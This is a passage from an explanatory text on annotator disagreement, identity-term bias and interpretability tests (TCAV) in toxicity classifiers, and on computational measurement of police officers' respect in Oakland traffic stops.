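If membership of a group is a rough guide, something else about annotators might work better. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four data sets of harmful language that record each annotator's ratings and background. Their model has roughly this form:

rating of item *i* by annotator *j* = effects of *j*'s traits + effects of *i*'s wording + interactions + *u<sub>j</sub>* + *v<sub>i</sub>* + error

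The term *u<sub>j</sub>* accounts for how harsh or lenient each annotator generally is, and *v<sub>i</sub>* accounts for how mild or offensive each item generally is. Without *u<sub>j</sub>*, a few harsh annotators who happen to be old could make age look important. The model also shrinks weak effects towards zero, and the researchers kept only effects whose 90% credible interval excluded zero.

In two of the data sets, no trait such as age, gender or race still had an effect of its own. An earlier analysis of one of these data sets had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the annotator term explains the difference. But some combinations mattered. In one data set, for example, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. So age can affect ratings of particular comments even when an analysis finds no effect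 of age on its own.

In the data set with the most comments, annotators had also said whether they were fine with seeing each comment and whether a website should remove it. These two answers were the only annotator characteristics with surviving effects of their own in all three samples the researchers drew from the data set. Attitudes to the specific comment therefore predicted ratings more consistently than demographics did. But wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic, and a developer can't learn a person's attitude to a comment without asking them about that comment.

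*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information that a developer could have in advance helps predict a person's verdicts. The study used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, which also supplied some of the situations in Social Chemistry. The data contain 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters and 3.6 million comments they had written elsewhere on the forum. A model had to predict each person's verdict on a new conflict from the post and some of that person's other comments.

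| What the model received about the commenter | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All of their other comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Up to five comments that disclose demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Up to five that disclose attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Up to five that disclose experiences | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Up to five that disclose relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |
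| The five comments most similar to the new post | 71.4% | 62.6 |

The accuracy figures look poor because about 70% of verdicts clear the person who posted, so a program that cleared everyone would be right that often. Its F1, averaged over the two verdicts, would be only about 41, however. Of the four types of disclosure, demographic ones raised F1 the most, but by less than three points over having no information. The demographic category was also loose, since it included statements such as "I'm an omnivore".

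The five most similar comments helped most, and 75% of such comments contained none of the four types of disclosure. Knowing what someone wrote about similar quarrels apparently helps more in predicting how they will judge a quarrel over a wedding than knowing their age or gender. The people studied chose to comment on one forum, so the result may not apply to paid annotators, who rarely leave thousands of earlier opinions to learn from.

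### Three ways to train on a split vote

Developers still have to turn conflicting labels into a target that a model can be trained on. Suppose an officer tells a driver with a foreign accent, "Your English is very good," and ten annotators label this remark, *x*. Seven, all born in the country, call it respectful (*y* = 0), and the other three, all immigrants, call it disrespectful (*y* = 1).

With a **majority vote**, the training label is 1 if more than half of the annotators answered 1, and 0 otherwise. Here the average answer is 0.3, so the label is 0. The model learns from this remark as if all ten annotators had found it respectful.

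A **label distribution** keeps the shares. The target is *q* = (*y*<sub>1</sub> + … + *y*<sub>10</sub>)/10 = 0.3, and training minimises

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the model's probability of "disrespectful". As in Delphi's training, the best *p* matches the share of answers, here 0.3. The model now learns that the remark is contested, but it can't distinguish three immigrants who object from three people who clicked the wrong button.

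Both of these targets depend on whom the developer recruited. If every immigrant objects and nobody else does, *q* is the proportion of immigrants on the panel. Raising that proportion from one in ten to six in ten raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.6 and changes the majority label to "disrespectful", although nobody has changed their mind.

**Annotator-conditioned prediction** adds information *a* about the annotator, so the model estimates *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*). Training minimises the sum of −log *p*(*y<sub>j</sub>* | *x*, *a<sub>j</sub>*) over all annotators *j*. If *a* records whether the annotator is an immigrant, the model can learn a probability near 1 for immigrants and near 0 for everyone else. A project on Los Angeles traffic stops, for instance, predicts different groups' ratings separately.

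| Method | What the model learns about the remark | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | It is respectful | That anyone objected |
| Label distribution | 30% find it disrespectful | Who objected |
| Conditioned on group | Immigrants object and others don't | Differences within each group |
| Conditioned on person | How each of the ten answered | Nothing from these labels, but it needs many labels per person |

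The information *a* can also be an annotator's identity number. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes several ways to build such a model. For ten annotators, a developer could train ten separate models, one model that outputs ten labels, or one shared model with a small output layer for each person. A single model could also learn an embedding for each annotator, which is a short list of numbers that represents the annotator's habits. Embeddings suit large projects best because thousands of annotators can share the same model, even if each has labelled only a few items.

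A conditioned model can reproduce the other two targets, whereas neither of them contains enough information to reproduce it. The developer chooses a weight *w*(*a*) for each kind of annotator and computes

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w*(*a*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*).

If half the drivers officers stop are immigrants, the developer can give immigrants a weight of 0.5. The remark about English then gets 0.5 instead of the 0.3 that came from recruitment.

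An older family of methods takes the opposite approach. Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 that each item has one true label and that annotators differ in how often they get it right. In a simple version of their method, each vote has a weight of log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the annotator's estimated accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of about 2.2 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives about 0.4. This works well when some annotators are careless. But the method estimates accuracy largely from agreement with others, so three immigrants who regularly object to remarks that the other seven annotators accept would look unreliable. Their votes would count for even less than in an ordinary majority vote.

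### Whose judgement should trigger an action

One reason to model each perspective separately is that majority voting favours whichever group is largest among the annotators. On remarks about immigrants, immigrants can be outvoted every time. Losing an occasional vote is normal, but a minority that always loses on the subjects that affect it most has no influence on the model. Xu and Jurgens therefore describe combining labels as a normative choice as well as a technical one. If developers keep the separate labels, other people can check who was outvoted and try a different way of combining the labels. Outsiders often saw harm where insiders saw none, so using insiders' labels could restore harmless posts as well as remove more comments.

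Opponents can accept all of this and still point out that a website must either leave a comment up or take it down, so someone has to choose how to weight the ten predictions. Representing everybody is not acceptable, because some annotators hold racist beliefs, and hardly anyone would want them to decide which anti-Black posts stay online. Once developers select perspectives on principle, they might do better to write the principle down as a rule that users can read and challenge. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines also produced far more agreement than asking annotators for their personal opinions, though somebody must still choose who writes the guidelines.

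Xu and Jurgens warn that using group labels risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's view from the average of their group. A model with few labels from immigrants may rely on a stereotype of what immigrants find offensive and present it as their view. The people these models are supposed to represent may also be the hardest to predict, and *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) treats poor predictions for annotators who answer less often, or differently from others, as a possible form of discrimination. Having language models play the part of a group does not easily solve these problems. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models that judge without any demographic information tend to agree with White, college-educated annotators, and giving them a demographic profile appears to make little difference on average.

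Some designers would let users choose what they see through settings. Chance and colleagues object that this shifts the work of moderation to the targets of abuse. A setting that hides the n-word would also hide Black users' friendly uses of it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents another design, which predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer choose the make-up of a simulated jury. The remark about English would probably count as disrespectful if eight of the twelve jurors were immigrants, but would probably pass if only three were. This design makes the choice of judges visible but gives no reason to prefer either jury.

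The arguments for separate perspectives most strongly support recording each person's label. Keeping the labels costs little once the developer has paid for them, and the developer can always compute a majority label later. The arguments give weaker support for penalizing people based on predicted group opinions, because demographics alone poorly predict what a person will say. A police department could use the three objections to send the remark about English to a human reviewer, without treating them as proof that the officer was disrespectful. It would still have to decide how many objections, and from whom, are enough to start a review, and both drivers and officers could ask it to defend that decision.

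## Tests of what toxicity classifiers have learned about identity and respect

A toxicity classifier can learn a standard that none of its annotators holds, even when they have labeled every comment sensibly. For example, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the Perspective API, found that early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

### Why "gay" looked toxic

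Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to word counts. Their training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which raters had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a separate test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, Bayes' rule gives

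P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 6% of those containing "heterosexual". Treating the word "gay" as evidence of abuse therefore reduced a classifier's training error.

To correct the problem, Dixon and colleagues added harmless uses of identity terms to the training data. They listed 51 terms and looked for those that appeared too often in toxic comments. They then took 4,620 passages containing such terms from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that encyclopaedia text isn't abusive. Raters checked 1,000 passages and agreed that 99.5% of them weren't abusive. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers also balanced the additions by length. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

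To measure the bias, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term *t*, they found the false positive rate FPR<sub>*t*</sub>, which is the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged, and compared it with the rate for all terms together:

total gap = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> |FPR − FPR<sub>*t*</sub>|.

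A total of zero would mean the model made this mistake equally often for every term. The added passages reduced the total by 29%, while the random passages increased it by 5%. On ordinary comments, the model's chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

The repair took little effort and narrowed the gaps, but did not close them completely. The same list of terms guided both the repair and the test, so the result doesn't cover words that weren't on the list. The templates are also much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a large test set of real online comments.

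### Project Respect

Hutchinson and colleagues took the positive statements for their normative approach from Project Respect. On the project's website, people entered up to three identity terms they would use for themselves, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "transgender", and then wrote positive statements containing those terms. By contrast, encyclopaedia articles that mention gay people seldom include their own words. The project's team recruited contributors at LGBTIQ+ community events, including Sydney's Mardi Gras and San Francisco Pride.

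Hutchinson and colleagues wanted sentences unlike most of what the internet contains. Asking people at a Pride event for something positive suits that aim, but it limits the kind of speech collected. People answering that request will rarely complain, joke at their own expense or quarrel with a friend. A model could handle all of their statements well and still penalise a gay man's complaint about his landlord.

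The researchers used these statements to examine two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, version 1 and version 6. Jigsaw had trained version 6 with bias reduction of the kind Dixon and colleagues describe. Hutchinson and colleagues worked with four sets of examples:

- comments from the web about LGBTIQ+ identities that raters had judged toxic
- comments from the same database, also about LGBTIQ+ identities, that raters had judged non-toxic (the "neutral" set)
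- the identity terms that Project Respect's contributors used for themselves
- the contributors' positive statements.

They looked inside the network to find out how each version linked these kinds of language with toxicity, instead of simply comparing the toxicity scores of the four sets.

### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed the method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), for image classifiers. Their standard example asks how much the concept "striped" matters when a network recognises a zebra. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, so every picture or comment becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number. For a toxicity model, the method works like this:

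1. Choose examples of a concept and some random examples, run them all through the network, and record their activations at one layer.
2. Fit a linear boundary that separates the concept examples from the random ones.
3. Take the normal to the boundary, the arrow at right angles to it that points to the concept's side. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each of a set of test comments, find out whether a tiny step along *v* would raise the toxicity score. If *h* is the part of the network that turns activations *a* into a score, the rate of change is ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.
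5. Count the share of test comments for which this rate is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the process with new random examples, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, *a*<sub>1</sub>, which responds to identity words, and *a*<sub>2</sub>, which responds to insults. The rest of the network computes toxicity as *a*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub>. Two positive statements about gay people have activations (3, 1) and (3, 2), and two random comments have (1, 3) and (2, 3). The line *a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub> separates the pairs, and its normal is *v* = (0.71, −0.71). The gradient of the score is (*a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>), so a step along *v* changes the score at a rate of 0.71 × (*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>). Here are four test comments:

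| Activations | Toxicity | Rate of change along *v* | Does the score rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | +0.7 | Yes |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1.4 | No |
| (4, 2) | 8 | −1.4 | No |
| (5, 3) | 15 | −1.4 | No |

The toxicity score rises for one comment in four, so the TCAV score is 0.25. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each rate. If all four rates were positive but tiny, it would be 1, so a high TCAV score indicates a consistent association but not necessarily a strong one.

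Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against an independent test. They trained image classifiers on photographs with captions written on them, then removed the captions to see which classifiers had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from heat maps of the important pixels were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that TCAV can work, though a caption is a much simpler concept than respect.

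### Versions 1 and 6 compared

Hutchinson and colleagues found high TCAV scores for both the toxic and the neutral web comments in version 1, but very different scores for the two sets in version 6. The two Project Respect sets had moderately high scores in version 1 and much lower ones in version 6.

The toxic and neutral comments came from the same database and both discussed LGBTIQ+ identities, so their shared topic can't explain why version 6 scored them differently. Version 1 gave both sets high scores, as one would expect if it reacted mainly to the topic.

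The lower scores for Project Respect are harder to interpret because its statements differ from ordinary comments in more than naming an identity. They are also cheerful, and many are probably in the first person. The two-neuron example shows that such extra differences can lower the score. Suppose the random comments had activations (1, 1) and (1, 2), and so contained no more insults than the positive statements did. The boundary would then be *a*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and the concept vector would be (1, 0). The rates of change for the four test comments would be 2, 1, 2 and 3, and the TCAV score would be 1 instead of 0.25.

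Both calculations use the same network and positive statements. The first vector stood for "more identity words and fewer insults", and the drop in insults hid that identity words made every comment look more toxic. Similarly, in the real comparison, the fall from version 1 to version 6 could reflect a weaker link between identity words and toxicity, or a stronger link between cheerful wording and harmlessness. Hutchinson and colleagues don't describe their random examples, so it is difficult to tell which explanation is right.

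Research has found this problem in image classifiers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call it entanglement, meaning that a vector labelled "striped" may also represent "red". In a skin cancer classifier, changing the contrast examples substantially changed what a vector represented. They also found that vectors for the same concept in two layers can affect the output differently. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites work in which vectors for one concept, learned from different sets of examples, pointed in quite different directions. Nicolson and colleagues still think the method is useful, but recommend testing several layers and checking each vector against related concepts.

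### Sentiment as a separate concept

Sentiment is a related concept to check, since unpleasant language and toxic language only partly overlap. "Muslims are grieving" is sad but not abusive, while "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult that contains a compliment. Both examples come from *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), which applied TCAV to an open-source toxicity classifier whose developer had already trained it to reduce bias between identity groups.

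They defined five levels of sentiment, each with 100 adjectives placed in the sentence "They are …". These sentences express almost nothing but sentiment, which avoids much of its entanglement with other features in natural comments. For the toxicity label, the average TCAV score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones, and 0 for neutral, positive and very positive ones. A control concept made from random tweets also scored 0. The classifier had therefore learned to treat negative descriptions of people as a sign of toxicity, which is reasonable.

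The pattern changed when the researchers replaced "They" with the name of a group. For some labels and groups, the classifier became sensitive to neutral adjectives, and in some cases even to positive ones, so that calling a group "wonderful" could count against it. The classifier did well on standard fairness measures, so the drop in Project Respect scores from version 6 of Perspective may not mean that version was free of such associations.

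### Associations and outcomes

Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish a fair process from a fair outcome. In their view, a classifier is unfair if it ignores a feature for some groups or gives it too much weight, even if its error rates are equal. That standard is defensible, but a TCAV score doesn't show whether a website will remove a comment, because websites act when a comment's toxicity score passes some threshold. If an identity word raises that score from 0.01 to 0.02, the association is real, but users won't notice it.

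The same bias can help or harm people depending on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives too high a toxicity score to every comment containing "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the bias harms people who want to discuss gay life. If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the website publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may make no difference. Dixon and colleagues therefore use "unintended bias" for a property of the model and "unfairness" for its effect on people.

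Measuring outcomes requires testing a classifier on real or realistic comments, and Perspective has performed poorly on these. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite two studies from 2021, two years after the comparison of versions 1 and 6, in which Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. They also cite evidence from 2025 that it missed hate against marginalised groups. Version 6 may well have been an improvement, but the false alarms continued after its release.

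### Moral content, judgement or a cue word

Researchers who look for morality inside language models also have to work out what a component responds to. The prompt "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgement and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated these possibilities in 14 language models with 1 to 14 billion weights each.

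The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words. Some pairs involve morality (comforting or mocking a crying child), and others involve etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or evidence. A third group only describes good or bad things, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that fitted those categories. They gave every model each pair with and without the word "morally".

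They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the worse phrase through the model, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved towards words such as "good" and "acceptable". This changes the model's activity more than TCAV's tiny step does, and the replacement is activity that the model itself produced.

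In early tests on one small model, 442 of its 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones. Because almost every head had larger effects on the moral pairs, this result didn't show that particular heads specialize in morality. The researchers therefore switched to measuring each head's share of the total effect, then tested the ten most promising heads in each model on the new pairs.

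| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The ten heads' share of the effect for moral pairs, divided by their share for other norms, with "morally" | 1.00 |
| The same ratio without "morally" | 0.90 |
| Drop in the preference for the better phrase after removing the heads, moral pairs, with "morally" | 23% |
| The same drop for other norms | 28% |

The supposedly moral heads matter just as much when a model judges bad manners. They may not be specific to norms either. When the word "morally" was left out, they accounted for the same share of the effect for pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general system for evaluation.

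Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are directions that a separate program learns in order to summarise a model's activations. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active for a phrase about a harvest as for a moral phrase when both ended in "is morally". They were nearly inactive for moral phrases without the word. Someone who had seen only moral prompts could have confidently labelled these features "morality".

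The models hold some information about morality specifically. For 81 to 92% of the prompts ending in "… is a matter of", they favoured the standard that the annotators had chosen. In seven of the eight models tested, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. Moral content evidently contributes to the verdict, but much less than the shared system does.

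These results come from short English phrases and from models that complete sentences, not from toxicity classifiers. They also depend partly on how the model answers. When the models chose between two phrases labelled A and B, removing the ten heads did more damage than every random removal in only about half of the models. The design is still worth copying in studies of respect. To test whether part of a model responds to an officer's respect for a driver, researchers could compare its response to pairs of polite and rude requests with its response to pairs of statements that differ only in how welcome the news is, such as "Your tail light is working" and "Your tail light is out". A part that reacts equally to both kinds of pair is responding to pleasantness.

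### The end of the Perspective API

Researchers outside Jigsaw will be unable to run new tests on Perspective after December 31, 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until then, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Many published results depend on the service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including work that used its scores to filter the training text of language models and then to grade those models. If the filter removes harmless writing about gay people, a grade from the same classifier won't reveal the loss. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without letting researchers keep using one version. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later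 version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

The scores may not reflect Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, which covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and are also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's labelling instructions let annotators call a comment toxic if either part was true. A rude comment that would drive nobody away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

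Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets. Researchers can use the scores to compare how Perspective rated comments about different groups. They cannot use them to repeat the comparison of versions 1 and 6, because TCAV needs a network's activations and gradients. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

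The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, has public weights, so anyone can run concept tests on it. Nejadgholi and colleagues' classifier comes from the same project. But Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. Newer open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

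## Measuring officers' respect in Oakland traffic stops

Toxicity classifiers detect abuse, and most traffic stops contain none. To compare ordinary stops, researchers need a score that also separates considerate sentences from neutral ones. Nick Camp's team, then at Stanford University, built such a score for Oakland, California. After four Oakland officers were accused of beating people and planting drugs on them, a legal settlement required the city's police to analyse their stops by race. According to Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach*, the department's federal monitor asked the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt for help. Eberhardt proposed using the officers' body camera recordings, which nobody in the department had thought of as data.

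### Ratings by people who didn't know the driver's race

Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, analysed 981 stops that 245 officers made in April 2014. The drivers were Black in 682 stops and White in 299. Professional transcribers typed out 183 hours of footage and marked who was speaking. After removing what officers said to dispatchers and to each other, the team had 36,738 utterances, each a turn of one or more sentences.

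Seventy people rated 414 of these utterances. Voigt's *Computing Social Meaning* describes them as Stanford undergraduates. They saw the officer's words and whatever the driver had said just before, but no names or information about the driver's race or gender. At least ten people rated each utterance, using four-point scales for how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. These are factual labels, because nobody asked the raters whether an officer had broken a rule.

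On the "respectful" scale, utterances to Black drivers scored 0.23 points lower than those to White drivers (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.34). The ratings were fairly consistent, with Cronbach's α, a measure of how closely a group's average ratings would agree with those of another similar group, ranging from 0.73 to 0.91 across the five scales. But α rises with the number of raters. With ten raters, those values correspond to an average correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.5 between any two raters, so the averages are far more reliable than one person's rating of one utterance.

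The five scales overlapped a good deal. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping scales with a few uncorrelated ones. The main component, which they called Respect, is roughly

0.50 × impartial + 0.49 × polite + 0.47 × friendly + 0.47 × respectful + 0.27 × formal,

and it accounts for 71% of the variation in the ratings. A second component, Formality, depends mostly on the "formal" scale and accounts for another 22%. Officers scored higher on Respect with White drivers, though only just significantly in this small sample, and equally on Formality. So the gap isn't simply a matter of officers chatting more casually with Black drivers.

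### From ratings to a formula

To score the other 36,000 utterances, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts Respect from features of the wording. They took most of the 32 candidate features from theories of politeness. Some soften an imposition, such as apologies, "please" and hedges like "probably". Others show that the speaker values the listener, such as greetings, formal titles, thanks and "drive safely". The formula has roughly the form

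Respect = *b*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *b<sub>k</sub>* log(1 + *n<sub>k</sub>*),

where *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of times feature *k* occurs in the utterance and *b<sub>k</sub>* is its weight.

The two licence requests show how this works. Suppose, with made-up weights, that "please" counts for 0.4, an informal title for −1.2 and a blunt command for −0.5, and that *b*<sub>0</sub> is zero. A feature that occurs once is multiplied by log 2, or 0.69. "Could I see your license and registration, please?" then scores 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28. "Hand over your license and registration, bro" scores (−1.2 − 0.5) × 0.69 = −1.17. The real model gave a sentence much like the curt request a similar score, as Voigt's examples show:

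| Officer's words | Respect score | Features present |
|---|---|---|
| "… No problem. Thank you very much, sir." | 2.07 | Reassurance, thanks, formal title |
| "There you go, ma'am. Drive safe, please." | 1.21 | Formal title, safety, "please" |
| "Sorry to stop you. My name's Officer …" | 0.84 | Apology, introduction |
| "Where are you guys coming from? Don't lie." | −0.57 | Question, blunt command |
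| "So let me see that registration stuff, bro." | −1.03 | Informal title |

Apologies and reassurance had the strongest influence on the score, according to Voigt (2019), in *Computational linguistic models of police-community interaction*.

The model explains about 26% of the variation in the Respect ratings. Its typical error is 0.840, almost the same as that of an average rater compared with the other raters (0.842). Voigt and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model does about as well as a person. Matching a person is a low standard here, however, because both errors are only about a seventh smaller than that of a program that gave every utterance the average score (about 0.98, calculated from the same figures).

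### The racial gap in a month of stops

Across all 36,738 utterances, officers' words to White drivers scored 0.05 higher in Respect than their words to Black drivers (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08), after the researchers adjusted for other differences between stops. This gap is tiny compared with the differences in score between the sentences in the table, but it is easier to see at the extremes. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. If each group's share of the utterances matched its share of the stops, about 13% of utterances to White drivers and 9% of those to Black drivers would be in the top tenth, and about 7% and 11% would be in the bottom tenth.

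The main analysis controlled for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. The researchers also checked several other explanations:

- Neither the area's crime rate nor its density of businesses significantly predicted respect in the 965 stops with a known location.
- Oakland officers rated how serious the offence was in 869 stops. Seriousness didn't predict respect either, and the gap remained.
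- The results barely changed when the researchers left out every stop with a search or an arrest.
- Among the 90 officers who had stopped both Black and White drivers, the individual gaps formed a roughly normal distribution, so a few extreme officers can't account for the average.
- The gap was already there in the first 5% of the interaction, before most drivers had had a chance to say much.

These checks make it hard to blame the gap on the neighbourhood or on rude drivers, but controlling for the result of the stop is questionable. In reading-group slides titled *Language from policy body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Simone Zhang (2019) objects that the result comes after the officer has seen the driver, and may itself depend on race. If officers cited Black drivers for small offences but White drivers only for serious ones, a comparison of cited drivers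 would not be comparing similar offences. Zhang adds that the raw averages are compelling without any controls, and the ratings of seriousness partly address this objection.

The linguist Dan Jurafsky, a co-author, describes the result differently in *Does This Vehicle Belong to You?* (2018). He reports extra respect for White drivers and no significant disrespect for Black drivers, which is difficult to reconcile with the figure of 61%. The score can't show which description is right, because its zero is roughly the average rated utterance and not a point where disrespect begins.

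### What officers said after training

Oakland's police responded with a course on procedural justice, which means treating people fairly, respectfully and openly. The researchers helped to prepare one of its five modules, which recommended five things to say or do in a traffic stop. In *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training*, Camp, Voigt and colleagues (2024) compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. The 122 officers in the sample didn't know that anyone was analysing their recordings.

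Word lists from the earlier study detected reassurance, concern for safety and titles in the transcripts. Trained coders read the opening of each stop to check whether the officer gave a greeting and a reason for the stop.

| Recommended behaviour | Odds after training, relative to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Express concern for the driver's safety | 1.81 | 1.13 to 2.90 |
| State the reason for the stop early | 1.60 | 0.98 to 2.60 |
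| Reassure the driver | 1.47 | 1.02 to 2.13 |
| Greet the driver or introduce oneself | 1.16 | 0.73 to 1.84 |
| Use only formal titles | 1.06 | 0.69 to 1.64 |

The average number of these behaviours per stop rose from about 3 to 3.4, and the odds that a stop contained all five more than doubled. The overall rise has the strongest statistical support (*p* = 0.007). None of the five behaviours, tested individually, showed a change that was significant at 0.01, a cautious threshold for five tests.

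When Camp and colleagues analysed only the stops of Black drivers, they found a statistically significant improvement after the training, but officers became slightly less likely to use only formal titles with these drivers, a change of borderline significance. They found no evidence that White drivers benefited more overall, but the data included only 93 stops of White drivers, so the uncertainty about that comparison is larger than the whole effect of the training.

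A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of training from other changes in the same weeks. Officers took the course at different times over eight months, which helps because a single event, such as a notorious video, would have come before training for some and after it for others. The stops before and after training were also similar in length, outcome, drivers and officers. A general drift towards politeness could still look like an effect of training, though it would have to be quick, since the two sets of stops were on average about four weeks apart. Comparing newly trained officers with colleagues still waiting for the course, in the same weeks, would have controlled for this drift. Four weeks is also too short to show whether the new habits lasted.

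### Whether the score measures respect

The course also taught officers some of the phrases on the word lists. An officer who adds "drive safe" to every stop will score higher on the count of those phrases, even if nothing else about the stop improves. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a number captures the concept it is named after. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea from the social sciences into research on fairness in machine learning, where models are often said to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

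Some evidence supports the Respect score. A valid measure should predict what respect is supposed to affect, and in Jurafsky's preliminary results, drivers used fewer angry words and swear words in the second half of a stop when the officer had scored higher in the first half. However, an irritable driver could have caused both a low score and the angry language. Jurafsky also reports that the racial gap reappeared when a large and racially diverse group rated the utterances, so it wasn't limited to ratings by Stanford students. In a related experiment that Camp describes for SPSP, customers at a Department of Motor Vehicles office who heard clips of officers talking to Black men trusted the officers' department less afterwards than those who heard officers talking to White men.

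Politeness is built into the score twice. The raters' "polite" and "respectful" scales have almost the same weight in the Respect component, so the component doesn't separate the two, and the researchers then chose mostly politeness features to predict that component. The score is best understood as a measure of how considerate an officer's words sound to a reader, which is only the outward side of respect. It also leaves out tone of voice. Camp's team found a racial gap in tone too, so a score based on words probably understates the overall gap.

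A polite but unjustified stop can score very well. "Sorry to stop you", with an introduction, scores 0.84 whether the driver ran a red light or did nothing wrong, because the formula counts words and has no information about the law or the driving. Officers can also ask intrusive questions politely. "Is this your car registered to you, sir?", from a real Oakland stop, includes a formal title. In Jurafsky's preliminary analysis, officers asked Black drivers more often whether the car was theirs. They were also twice as likely to tell Black drivers that they were getting off lightly, although they let both groups off with a warning equally often. A driver could reasonably find both remarks disrespectful, even from a polite officer.

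A very polite officer can still fail to meet the legal requirements for consent, so researchers have to measure something other than courtesy to find out whether officers respect people's rights. Eberhardt and Voigt have since used AI to analyse nearly 1,800 New York police videos, according to Stanford SPARQ's *Jennifer Eberhardt's Work on AI and Policing Featured in Mercury News*. They assessed whether officers met the consent requirements during street stops.

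### A department's average and one officer's grade

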